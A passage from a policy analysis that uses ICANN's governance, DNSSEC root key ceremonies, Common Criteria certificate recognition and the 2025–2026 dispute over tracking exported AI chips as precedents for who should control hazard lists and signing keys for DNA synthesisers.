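Rejecting a budget or removing the whole board requires the support of four of the five groups, with at most one objection. Rejecting an ordinary bylaw change or approving a fundamental one requires the support of three, again with at most one objection. The governments' committee can't vote on a challenge to a decision that followed its unanimous advice.

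If the community rejects a budget, ICANN operates on a caretaker budget. In February 2018 it approved one for the IANA work along with the ordinary budget, so a budget dispute could not halt changes to the root. The synthesisers' baseline ruleset has the same purpose, but nobody has to decide its contents during a dispute.

### Which powers the community has used

In January 2025 the community used its power to approve ICANN's proposed changes to the fundamental bylaws. In mid-2026 the country-code and address organisations wrote to ICANN supporting further changes, which would affect the Customer Standing Committee and the reviews of PTI.

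Rejection is much rarer. After ICANN changed its bylaws in 2023, nobody petitioned against the change within the three weeks allowed, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2023). The At-Large Advisory Committee, which represents ordinary users, petitioned against a bylaw change on 1 June 2026. The Administration ended the process eight days later, apparently because no other group had supported the petition (*Rejection Process Termination Notice*, 2026).

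In 2025 the same committee had tried to challenge ICANN for delaying a review of ICANN's own accountability. Domain Incite's *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* calls this the first attempt to use the community's powers against ICANN. The request needed the support of three of the five groups. The generic-domain group postponed its vote until after the deadline, and the governments and the address organisation apparently took no public position. That left the committee with at most one ally, so its request failed without any group having to vote against it.

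If nobody acts, an ordinary bylaw change takes effect, but a change to the fundamental bylaws fails. The synthesisers' authority could use both rules. New hazards could go on the list unless enough of the other parties objected within three weeks, while a change of signers could need those parties' explicit approval. Otherwise, the drafters would gain a lot from most people having no time to read drafts.

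In a dispute over .org, the domain that many charities use, the most effective check came from outside the community. In 2019 the non-profit Internet Society agreed to sell the company that runs .org to a private equity firm. The address organisation used its right to demand ICANN's records on the sale, but ICANN refused, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*. In April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises the state's charities, urged ICANN to block the sale. Two weeks later the board did so, citing his letter.

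Tripti Sinha, who chairs ICANN's board, said on the handover's tenth anniversary that the model had "endured technological and geopolitical change" (ICANN (2026)). It has, but the community has never rejected a budget or removed the board, and nobody has moved the IANA work to another operator. Perhaps the threat of using these powers is enough, as it may have been under NTIA. Or perhaps five groups with different interests can't agree to use them.

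### The root key ceremony

Since 2010 a signature has protected the root zone so that resolvers can detect a forged copy. Verisign signs the file with a working key that it changes every quarter, and ICANN signs Verisign's working keys with the root key, which resolvers trust in advance. ICANN therefore needs the root key only about four times a year, and uses it in a public ceremony at a guarded site in either El Segundo, California, or Culpeper, Virginia.

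Each site has seven crypto officers, volunteers from many countries who don't work for ICANN, Verisign or the US government. At least three must take part. The key never leaves a hardware security module like the ones DigiNotar used, and the ceremony goes roughly like this:

1. ICANN's staff and the officers pass through a series of locked doors. One employee opens a safe that contains the modules, and another opens a safe full of deposit boxes.
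2. Each officer opens a box with a metal key that he or she has brought from home, takes out a smartcard in a sealed bag, and checks the bag's number against the record of the last ceremony.
3. The administrator starts a laptop that has no hard disk, connects it to a module, and activates the module with three officers' cards.
4. A Verisign representative reads out the fingerprint of the file of working keys, converted into words. Everyone compares the words with those on the screen.
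5. The module signs the keys. Staff switch it off and return everything to the safes in new numbered bags, while a witness notes the time of each step in a printed script.

Anyone can watch the root key ceremonies online. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) has the broadcast and audit footage of the ceremony of 12 August 2026. The agenda was to sign the working keys for the last quarter of the year and destroy two old modules. IANA (2026) reports that auditors have found no exceptions in the handling of the root key for sixteen years in a row.

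The officers guard access to the key but have no say over the root zone. If ICANN and Verisign wrongly deleted a country from it, Verisign would sign the altered file with its own working key, and no officer would see it. Nobody took over NTIA's job of confirming each change. A synthesiser authority could copy the whole ceremony and still leave one company in charge of the hazard list. The number and nationality of the key holders would limit what goes on the list only if they had to approve the list itself, as in the *k*-of-*n* designs.

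In February 2020 the lock on a safe in El Segundo failed, and a locksmith had to drill into it, which delayed the ceremony by four days. Two months later the pandemic kept the officers at home. Several mailed their keys to ICANN's staff in sealed bags, and the officers followed online as the staff signed nine months' worth of working keys instead of the usual three. ICANN could sign this far ahead because the signatures carry future dates. If the ceremonies had stopped altogether, the last signatures would eventually have expired, and resolvers that check them would have rejected the root zone.

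In an emergency, ICANN's staff could run the ceremony with keys the officers no longer held. The officers had agreed to this, and anyone could watch. Public scrutiny probably protects the root key more than the officers' physical control does, because ICANN's staff run both sites and can hire a locksmith to open the locks.

### Changing the root key

A resolver accepts a new root key only after seeing it in the root zone, validly signed by the old key, for 30 days. If during that time it receives a validly signed list of keys that omits the new one, it starts counting again. A thief with the old key therefore has to control what a resolver sees for a month to make it accept a key of the thief's choosing.

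The same rule would help in the race described earlier between the synthesiser company and a thief to replace a stolen root key. The company could keep resetting the count for the thief's key by sending out lists without it. But the thief could do the same to the company's replacement key, so technicians would still have to visit the machines, though the rule would give them time to do it.

ICANN planned to replace the first root key in October 2017 but postponed the change by a year. Some resolvers had begun to report which keys they trusted, and a worrying share seemed to have only the old one. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) attributes the delay to noisy measurements. Nobody registers resolvers, so ICANN had no list of those the change might break.

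The change went ahead on 11 October 2018. According to APNIC Labs, the research arm of the Asia-Pacific address registry, ICANN said it had heard of only two internet providers with outages that might be connected. A presentation to ccNSO (2018), the country-code group, listed "We were lucky this time" among its lessons and said the publicity campaign had also helped. It also warned that counting resolvers is different from counting users, because one resolver may serve a household or a whole country.

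The key was supposed to last about five years, according to APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), but its successor stayed in use for eight. ICANN attributes the delay to pandemic restrictions on the ceremonies, followed by a change of hardware modules that required a new key. Staff had already created a key in 2023 and abandoned it. As with the Microsoft key that Storm-0558 used, sensible reasons for delay left an old key in use.

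ICANN published the new key in January 2025, 21 months before it was needed, and by July 2026 more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had adopted it. Branscombe (2026), in *Key change*, warned that the exceptions might include AI-written software with its own domain name settings. The change took place on 11 October 2026, and Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German report from the following days, found no known major disruption. An administrator complained of undelivered email on servers running older versions of Ubuntu, and the owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware had only the old key.

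ICANN said on 15 October that the change was complete and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

Both changes went well, but the root's managers had more than a year to prepare and no stolen key forced them to hurry. Also, if a resolver misses the change, its owner can download the new key or turn the check off, whereas the synthesisers' owners must not be able to turn off theirs.

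### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke the domains .ru, .рф and .su, help revoke the certificates of sites using them, and shut down the root servers in Russia. Revoking the domains would have cut off most Russian websites and email addresses, including those of people who opposed the war.

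ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused two days later in a published letter. He wrote that ICANN existed to keep the internet working and had no power to impose sanctions. ICANN doesn't issue certificates, and independent organisations run many of the root servers. He also argued that if ICANN acted alone against one country, others would stop trusting it. The regional registry for Europe refused a similar request to take back Russian addresses.

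ICANN refused Ukraine's request when sympathy for Ukraine was at its height, which is evidence that it can resist pressure to take sides. But refusing Ukraine was easier than refusing an order from Washington would be, because Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN and ICANN could comply with the rules by doing nothing.

Victims of terrorist attacks who had won damages against Iran asked American courts to let them seize its domain, .ir, from ICANN, along with the Syrian and North Korean domains. In August 2016 a federal appeals court refused, with the support of the US government. The judges were concerned about the harm to everyone who used .ir and the risk that other countries would stop following ICANN's root.

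### Recording names and forbidding sequences

That risk protects the root in a way that would not work for the synthesisers. The root zone is authoritative only because the operators of resolvers and root servers choose to use it, as root server operators showed when they followed Postel in 1998. If ICANN deleted a country for political reasons, that country and its friends could publish their own file the same day. The same name might then lead to different places in different countries, which discourages ICANN from abusing its power and countries from leaving. A synthesiser's owner can't leave, because the machine prints only under a root key built in at the factory.

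Writing a hazard list is also a very different job from ICANN's. ICANN mostly records who runs each domain, and its bylaws forbid it to regulate what people publish there. It can treat Russia and Ukraine alike by leaving both entries alone. The people who write a hazard list must decide which research is too dangerous and who may do it anyway, so they can't stay neutral by doing nothing. If they refused to act on a request to add a pathogen, they would be deciding to let laboratories print it. ICANN can also take years to settle a dispute, as it did over .xxx, whereas a new pandemic virus might need to be listed within hours.

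The American ban on a government-led replacement would be hard to repeat. Resolvers follow the root voluntarily, but governments would have to ban the sale of synthesisers that don't check the list, and they will want a say in what the list contains. They might accept a separation like that of PTI from ICANN, in which one body writes the list, another operates the signing equipment, and hospitals measure how quickly the operator issues approvals. The threat to replace the operator would be more credible if a second organisation had already rehearsed the work.

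The root remained under American jurisdiction after the handover. ICANN, PTI and Verisign are all American, and both key sites are in the United States. US sanctions apply to ICANN, which may need a Treasury licence before dealing with organisations in a sanctioned country. In 2018 a working group of ICANN's community recommended that ICANN seek a general licence for such dealings so that it would not have to apply each time.

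Some critics wanted the United States to grant ICANN immunity from US courts, as it has done for at least one other non-profit, the International Fertilizer Development Center in Alabama. B and C might ask A to grant the synthesiser authority the same immunity, to keep A's judges and ministers away from its keys. However, the empowered community can remove ICANN's directors only because a Californian court would enforce that right, and California's attorney general opposed the .org sale. Full immunity would remove these protections too, unless the founding agreement named a court where users and governments could still sue.

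## How countries recognise each other's security certificates

Even if A, B and C agreed on who should hold the synthesisers' signing keys, the machines could still be badly built. If a laboratory in A has tested them, B has to decide whether to rely on the laboratory's results or pay to repeat the tests. Governments that buy smartcards, firewalls and other security products have faced this choice since the 1990s.

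### What a certificate covers

A product security certificate is an official statement that a product meets a written set of security claims. The vendor writes the claims or adopts a standard set for that type of product, called a protection profile, and pays for the evaluation. An independent laboratory studies the design, tests the product and tries to break it. A certification body, often a government agency, reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. Buyers, especially government departments, may require one.

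Most laboratories follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for writing and testing such claims. It has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1, which involves little more than testing the finished product, to EAL7, which includes a mathematically verified design. The level measures how thoroughly the laboratory checked the claims, not how much protection the product gives. A vendor that chooses its own claims could therefore get a high-level certificate for the lock on a synthesiser's case without anyone examining the proof checker.

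### The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), governments accept certificates issued in one another's countries. The Common Criteria website listed 36 members in August 2026. Eighteen issue certificates, including the United States, Germany, France, India, Japan and South Korea. The other eighteen, including Israel, Ukraine, Indonesia and the United Kingdom, only accept them, so they don't need to set up their own schemes. Common Criteria's *News and Events* records that New Zealand stopped issuing certificates in November 2022.

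Vendors benefit because one evaluation can serve many markets. The evaluation company atsec (2012) pointed out that a customer who wants a certificate outside the arrangement has to pay the whole cost.

In 2012 members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. But laboratories testing products against vendors' own claims could test them quite differently, so an EAL4 certificate from one country might mean less than one from another. That September the CCRA's management committee proposed collaborative protection profiles, which governments, vendors and laboratories write together and which state both the security requirements and the tests. According to the CCRA, every member nation liked the idea, but two objected to recognising all other certificates only up to EAL2.

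The 2014 revision adopted the limit anyway. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, members now recognise certificates up to EAL4 only if the product meets a collaborative profile. If a German laboratory examines a product at EAL5 against the vendor's own claims, Japan recognises it only as EAL2.

atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) took the proposal as an admission that some nations no longer trusted others' certificates at the old levels. That is a guess about motives by a company with a stake in the outcome, but it fits the committee's own stated aim of comparable and reproducible results.

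### Europe's deeper arrangement and its replacement

A group of European governments went further in the mutual recognition agreement of SOG-IS (2010), accepting one another's certificates above EAL4 for certain kinds of product, such as smartcards, that a few specialised laboratories had learned to evaluate.

The EU's own scheme, EUCC, has replaced the member states' national schemes. It uses the same Common Criteria, and a certificate from any member state is valid in all of them. According to ENISA's *EUCC in Application!* (2025), states could issue certificates from 27 February 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", and forbids vendors to assess their own products. At least every five years, experts from other countries must inspect each body that issues "high" certificates.

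SOG-IS's *Certificate validity* points out that older certificates often had no expiry date, so buyers couldn't tell whether a certified product was still suitable. An EUCC certificate normally lasts at most five years. National authorities must recheck a sample of at least 4% of certificates every year. If a product has a serious flaw that the vendor can't repair, the certification body must withdraw its certificate.

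Countries outside the EU that want the EU to recognise their EUCC certificates must sign an agreement with it. They need a public supervisory authority that is independent of the bodies it supervises and can investigate and punish them. For certificates at the "high" assurance level, the two sides must also inspect each other's certification bodies.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act, the law behind the scheme. Its *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) acknowledges that the wider certification programme has stalled. The proposal would also let the Commission designate a country as a security risk because of its laws or conduct. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Cybersecurity Act 2*, a law firm's summary, suppliers under that country's control would then be excluded from EU certification. If the EU designated country A, the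 synthesiser company could be refused a certificate however well its machines performed in the laboratory.

China and Russia are not members of the CCRA. Both have published national versions of the Common Criteria text, but each runs its own scheme, with its own approved laboratories and rules for cryptography. Recognition therefore requires both a common standard and governments' trust in the people who apply it.

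### Certificates that were wrong or late

In October 2017 researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic published a flaw known as ROCA in security chips made by the German company Infineon. Some of the chips had certificates at EAL5 or above. The chips were used in identity cards, passports and laptops, and created keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and signature. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, and is safe only if nobody can work out the primes.

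Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's software took a short cut. It tried only numbers of the form

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*),

where *M* is the product of the first few dozen primes, *k* and *a* are random, and "mod *M*" means the remainder after dividing by *M*. No small prime divides a number of this form, so the chip wasted less time on bad candidates. But relatively few numbers have this form. For a prime 256 bits long, the random choices amounted to only about 99 bits.

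The short cut also made the weak public keys easy to identify. Both *p* and *q* leave a remainder that is a power of 65537, so their product does too, and anyone could check for this almost instantly. The researchers estimated that breaking one 2,048-bit key would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing. Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with the affected chips, and in November 2017 it suspended their certificates until the owners updated them.

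Every key the chips made was a valid RSA key, so testing whether the keys worked would not have revealed the problem. Infineon had kept its method of generating keys secret, and the researchers found the pattern by studying the keys the chips produced.

Researchers at the same university have since analysed the public archives of Common Criteria certificates. One study traced references among 5,394 of them and found that at least a tenth of the certified products rely on a group of a dozen components. A flaw in one of those could affect products from many vendors and countries, as ROCA did. Most of the archive is ordinary text, with no simple way to look up which certified products a new flaw affects, so another study used software to match certificates with the US government's database of known flaws. EUCC now requires certificate holders to warn the holders of certificates that depend on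 their products.

Certificates can also arrive too late. The United States and Canada jointly certify cryptographic products under a standard called FIPS 140, and US federal agencies may use only certified products to protect sensitive information. Laboratories began testing against the current version in September 2020, and the first certificates appeared about two years later. Vendors have often waited more than a year for government reviewers to start on a laboratory's finished report. To shorten the queue, the programme began issuing interim certificates that expire sooner.

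The delay matters because a certificate covers one version of a product. When the vendor repairs a flaw, the new version may have no certificate, so a buyer has to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a safer, uncertified one. If the synthesiser company improved its proof checker every three months and each review took a year, a machine that ran only certified versions would be about four versions behind. Certifying each hazard list would be unworkable, since the list may change daily. In December 2025 the Commission amended EUCC's rules for carrying a certificate over to a changed product (European Commission's *Amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2025)).

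A product keeps working after its certificate is withdrawn. The authority could change this by renewing licences only for machines with a valid certificate. But then a certification body could stop all 600 synthesisers by withdrawing one certificate, so hospitals would need time to repair or replace them first.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have recognised one another's work for decades. The authority in the maker's country examines a new aircraft in detail, and authorities elsewhere usually check only selected points. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for the detailed examination of Boeing's aircraft, and it had delegated much of the work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees.

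Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor set off software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. China grounded the model the day after the second crash. That same day the FAA told other authorities that it still considered the model airworthy. The EU and many other countries grounded it on 12 March anyway, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

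After the FAA cleared a modified version of the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020, other authorities still made their own decisions about it. The EU's regulator did its own review and approved the aircraft in January 2021 with additional conditions. China approved it in December 2021, but Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. China was in a trade dispute with the United States for much of this time, so safety may not have been its only reason for waiting.

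Each country could withdraw its recognition within hours because it controls its own airspace. Country C could similarly forbid its hospitals to use the synthesisers, but it could not make the synthesisers safer without a key.

### A machine that crosses a border

Suppose a hospital in country A gives its synthesiser to a hospital in country C. A's hazard list has 200 entries and C's has 180, with 150 in common. So A restricts 50 hazards that C does not, and C restricts 30 that A does not. The agreement between the two countries determines what the machine will print in C.

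| Arrangement | Restricted in C after the move | Conflict with C's rules |
|---|---|---|
| One world certificate, every country's entries | 230 hazards | Refuses 50 that C permits |
| One world certificate, shared entries only | 150 hazards | Prints 30 that C restricts |
| Mutual recognition of A's certificate and list | A's 200 hazards | Refuses 50 that C permits and prints 30 that C restricts |
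| Same hardware, national lists | C's 180 hazards | None, once the machine has switched |

With one world certificate, the move changes nothing because the countries have already agreed on a common list of restrictions. That agreement is hard to reach. If the list includes everything that either country restricts, C's vaccine laboratory may need a foreign body's approval for work that is legal at home. If it includes only what both restrict, each country gives up protections it thought necessary. The major powers have not even agreed to accept one another's tests of firewalls, so they are unlikely to agree on a single list soon.

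Mutual recognition works well when countries have the same requirements and only doubt each other's testing. A and C both want a checker that rejects false proofs and a case that shows any tampering, so C could accept A's certificate for those features. Mutual recognition works badly for the hazard lists, because C may trust A's laboratories completely and still disagree with A about which research to allow. A laboratory in C could also evade C's rules by importing a machine from A.

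National lists on common hardware avoid this, but the machine needs a reliable way to determine which country's list applies. A satellite receiver is not enough, because a thief can fake the signal. If C's signature alone could switch a machine to C's list, anyone with C's key could switch machines that were still in A and print the 50 sequences that only A restricts. If A also had to sign, A could refuse to release a machine that a hospital in C had acquired lawfully.

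One compromise is for the machine to enforce both lists until A releases it. If A has not released it after 60 days, the release could happen automatically, unless A and one other country report the machine stolen. The hospital could do most of its ordinary work in the meantime. Approvals that A issued to the previous owner should lapse at once, since C has never examined them.

### Whether a proof makes recognition easier

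Suppose A's company has proved that the circuit in its synthesisers starts printing only after the checker has accepted a proof. B's regulator can run the company's proof through a checker written by its own staff and get the same answer without trusting anyone in A. The CCRA has tried to make results reproducible by having governments, vendors and laboratories write the tests together, whereas checking a proof is reproducible without that joint work.

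The present rules waste this advantage. An EAL7 evaluation includes formal proofs about the design, but unless the product meets a collaborative profile, other CCRA members recognise its certificate only up to EAL2. The proof usually stays in confidential files with the vendor and the laboratory. If the vendor published the proof and the model of the circuit, B would not need to rely on the certificate for what the proof covers. But vendors may not want competitors to see their designs.

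B would still have to accept the specification, so its experts would have to read it for missing requirements. Infineon could have correctly proved that its software always produced two primes of the right length, even if the specification omitted the requirement that nobody could guess them. B's experts could review the specification once, with their counterparts in A and C, much as CCRA members write collaborative profiles.

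The hardware is harder to check, because the proof is about a model of the circuit and B's hospitals receive physical machines. B could take some of them apart and compare them with the model. If someone had altered 30 of the 600 machines, a random sample of 24 would include at least one of them about 70% of the time, but if someone had altered only one, the chance would be 4%. B might therefore also want to take part in making the processors, as in the flexHEG proposals for rival blocs to design them jointly or each install their own.

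## The dispute over tracking and licensing AI chips, 2025–2026

American companies design most of the advanced AI chips, and the US government decides which foreign buyers may have them, which gives it something close to a certification authority. Since 2025, politicians, chip makers and foreign governments have argued over whether exported chips should also report their location, and whether anyone should be able to turn them off. The disputed systems check a chip's identity or location rather than a proof, but they are the closest current case because the dispute is about who has power over machines that somebody else has bought.

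### How a reply limits a chip's distance

Delay-based location checks work because no signal travels faster than light. A landmark server, a computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it signed with a key built in at the factory. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that completes a round trip with a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. Busy networks and roundabout cables only add delay, so they can make a near chip look distant but not the reverse.

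Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says satellite positioning would not work as a substitute, because the signals are too weak inside data centres and easy to fake. It cites an estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers costing about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Kellerman says in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that a start-up has already located an Nvidia H100 chip to within 500 kilometres by timing its replies to Google's data centres.

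Someone who extracted a chip's key could defeat the method by putting another computer near the server to answer in the chip's place. The method also requires everyone to trust whoever runs the servers, and it can't show who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia over the internet, the chip still passes every location check. The Commerce Department had to address that practice with a separate rule in November 2026.

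### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* on 8 May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led the House version. The Senate bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would have to tell the government if they had credible information that a chip had moved, reached a different user or been tampered with. The Secretary would also have to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include turning them off, and impose any method he found appropriate.

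Later drafts dropped that study. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) added a clause under which nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The clause remains in the text that Huizenga offered for the House's defence bill, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 2026).

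Under the June 2026 text, the Secretary would have a year to write the final rule. A chip's owner or exporter could satisfy it with site inspections, signed declarations that every chip is accounted for, delay-based checks, or another method that Commerce found convincing. Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. The Secretary could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and the figures behind the decision. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

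The Act would therefore let Commerce find a smuggled chip. It would not order the department to require kill switches, but it would not forbid them either, and it would leave the department's other powers unchanged. It would also require the Secretary to study ways of preventing unauthorised use and let him require the ones he finds appropriate. If a later Secretary required kill switches, their legality would be open to dispute, but a foreign owner would have trouble getting a judge to hear the challenge, because the Act keeps the export-control statute's exemption from ordinary judicial review.

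Supporters of the Act argue that paper controls have failed. FDD Action, an American group that lobbied for the Act, cites in its *Action Alert* (2026) a *Financial Times* report that smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months. It says the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls can't keep up with smuggling on this scale. Kellerman quotes an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, about a tenth of China's capacity for training AI models. Nvidia called the diversion "a drop in the ocean" beside the capacity China already has. Kellerman also mentions estimates of up to 40% of training capacity, which would be hard to reconcile with Nvidia's claim. All these figures are rough because smuggling is hidden.

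The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval of the Act on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act. The Trump administration had discussed it and two related bills with lawmakers without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the Act needed to go into the final package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* attributes this to unnamed people, who said negotiators had made minimal changes. Congress had not yet voted on the package,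 though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### Foster's licences

In 2027, Foster will go further and propose licences for operating advanced processors, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), a Spanish-language account of his interview with *MIT Technology Review*. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

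He already had the idea in spring 2025, when he planned a bill that would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling*. The Chip Security Act, which he later co-sponsored, contained no such requirement. His party will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves his chances, but the bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

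Such a law would resemble the offline licensing that Petrie designed, and it would create the off-switch that the Chip Security Act avoids. Foster wants to enforce export rules, so Commerce would presumably issue the licences.

### What Nvidia says and what it does

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has opposed the Act from the start. In July 2025 it joined other trade groups in a letter that called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first. In March 2026 it objected that the requirements were new, untested and possibly infeasible. The companies also fear losing sales. According to Transformer, Nvidia argues that foreign customers who distrust its chips may buy from a competitor, most obviously Huawei.

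The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies that Nvidia itself has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". It also argues that the trade groups are demanding a test at global scale that nobody can run without first deploying the system. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could certainly meet the Act's requirements. Nvidia did not comment on his account. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security, according to two sources quoted in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

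Nvidia's own product weakens the objection further. In December 2025 the company presented Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor the condition and inventory of their chips. TRT World reported that installation was optional and that the software estimated a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia confirmed that the software could identify the country a chip was in, but did not say whether this would help against smuggling.

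On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI would have to use Fleet Intelligence software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software will verify which chips the providers have, and where, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive answered senators' questions about diverted chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls the company's new openness to export limits a notable shift.

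By then the software covered more than 100,000 chips, according to Nvidia, so it works on large fleets. The trade groups still have a point about testing, because customers had mostly installed it for their own benefit, whereas a smuggler would leave it out or disconnect the chips. Under the Act, Commerce could require a report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Smuggling could then trigger a report, but so could a broken network cable. No published figures show how often either happens.

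The software's purpose also changed in less than a year. It began as an optional tool for customers' own use, but some customers now have to use it as a condition of doing business, and it supplies evidence about them to a foreign government. No legislature voted on that change, and no other country had to agree to it. Critics of Apple's plan to scan photographs feared that the scanning would be expanded in a similar way.

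### Beijing and the third countries

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with American export limits. Transformer suggests that the American bill had fuelled the regulator's concern. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips have no kill switches or back doors, and that both are a bad idea because attackers could find and use them.

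A delay-based check needs neither, so the regulator's question treated two different things as one. The question was still reasonable, because when Nvidia received the summons, the Senate bill would have required Commerce to study how to change what smuggled chips could do, and Foster had already proposed preventing unlicensed chips from starting. Kellerman describes a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang which suggests that a chip could shut itself down after moving to an unauthorised area. Nvidia's assurance covers the chips as they are, but the company signs their firmware, so it could add a control later, and an American law could require it to. A Chinese customer can refuse to install new firmware, but would then miss the security fixes.

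Countries other than America and China have less say than either. Kellerman, an American commentator, calls tracking combined with remote disabling "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America". He compares the worry to European unease about the F-35, an American fighter aircraft that apparently has no kill switch but depends on updates and spare parts the United States could withhold. He doubts that the EU can reduce its dependence soon, since forecasts put its share of world chip manufacturing at only 11.7% by 2030.

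The June 2026 text would treat foreign owners less favourably than American ones. A company headquartered in the United States could satisfy the rule by certifying that it controls and accounts for its own chips abroad. A cloud company in country C could do that only if the Secretary judged it reliable, and would otherwise need inspections or electronic checks. Commerce could also vary its requirements by region, and the Secretary could add any country to the list of forbidden destinations. The text's one concession is that Commerce must explain how its rule would apply where local law restricts sending data abroad.

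Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features would give attackers a new way into chips that allied countries also rely on. The Act's sponsors expect tracking to make Washington willing to approve larger and faster shipments to those countries, but the Act would require Commerce only to recommend where it could relax the controls. Malaysia could still benefit from accepting tracking in return for easier supply, since Commerce moved to restrict its shipments in November because Chinese companies were using data centres there.

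### Who would have each power

The table applies the five powers from the synthesiser example to the chips. The last column follows Aarne and Petrie's design for a treaty.

| Power | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Nvidia's programme | Multilateral scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Commerce, after consulting three other departments | Nvidia, within Commerce's export rules | All the approving states together |
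| Signing it | The chip maker, if the check uses software | Nvidia | Every approver, each with its own key |
| Issuing approvals | Commerce, through export licences | Commerce for the export, Nvidia for the sale | Any one major state |
| Revoking and disabling | Commerce can punish exporters and refuse new licences. Nobody gains an off-switch | Nvidia can stop supplying a customer | Chips stop only if every issuer refuses to renew |
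| Changing who has these powers | Congress | Nvidia, unless a law overrides it | All the approving states together |

Commerce would write the rule but hold no key, and Nvidia holds keys but has to obey Commerce. Both are in the same country, like the three key holders under one court, so dividing these roles gives a user in C very little protection.

Companies can also put pressure on regulators. *The New York Times* reported that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Justice Department then took over the case. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, and Megaspeed says it obeys the law. The order of events doesn't prove that Nvidia influenced the decision. But under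 Nvidia's programme, Nvidia collects the evidence and Commerce audits it, so an outside auditor would be useful to both.

Export rules can change quickly. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell H200 chips, which are more powerful than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. In November members of both parties were trying to pass a law banning sales of the most advanced chips to China. Under a veto system like Aarne and Petrie's, both the loosening and the tightening would have needed the other approvers' signatures.

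Foster's proposal would change the third and fourth rows of the first column. If Commerce issued operating licences, it could stop chips that depended on them in any country, and no other issuer could keep those chips running.

### Why a national authority came first

The first authority to emerge in this case was a national export agency, the US Commerce Department, working through the manufacturer, Nvidia. Commerce already had the legal power to refuse exports, and chip smuggling made Congress want to strengthen that power. Nvidia had built identity keys into its chips and could supply the software. A multilateral scheme would have needed a treaty, a new organisation and a reason for the United States to share its power.

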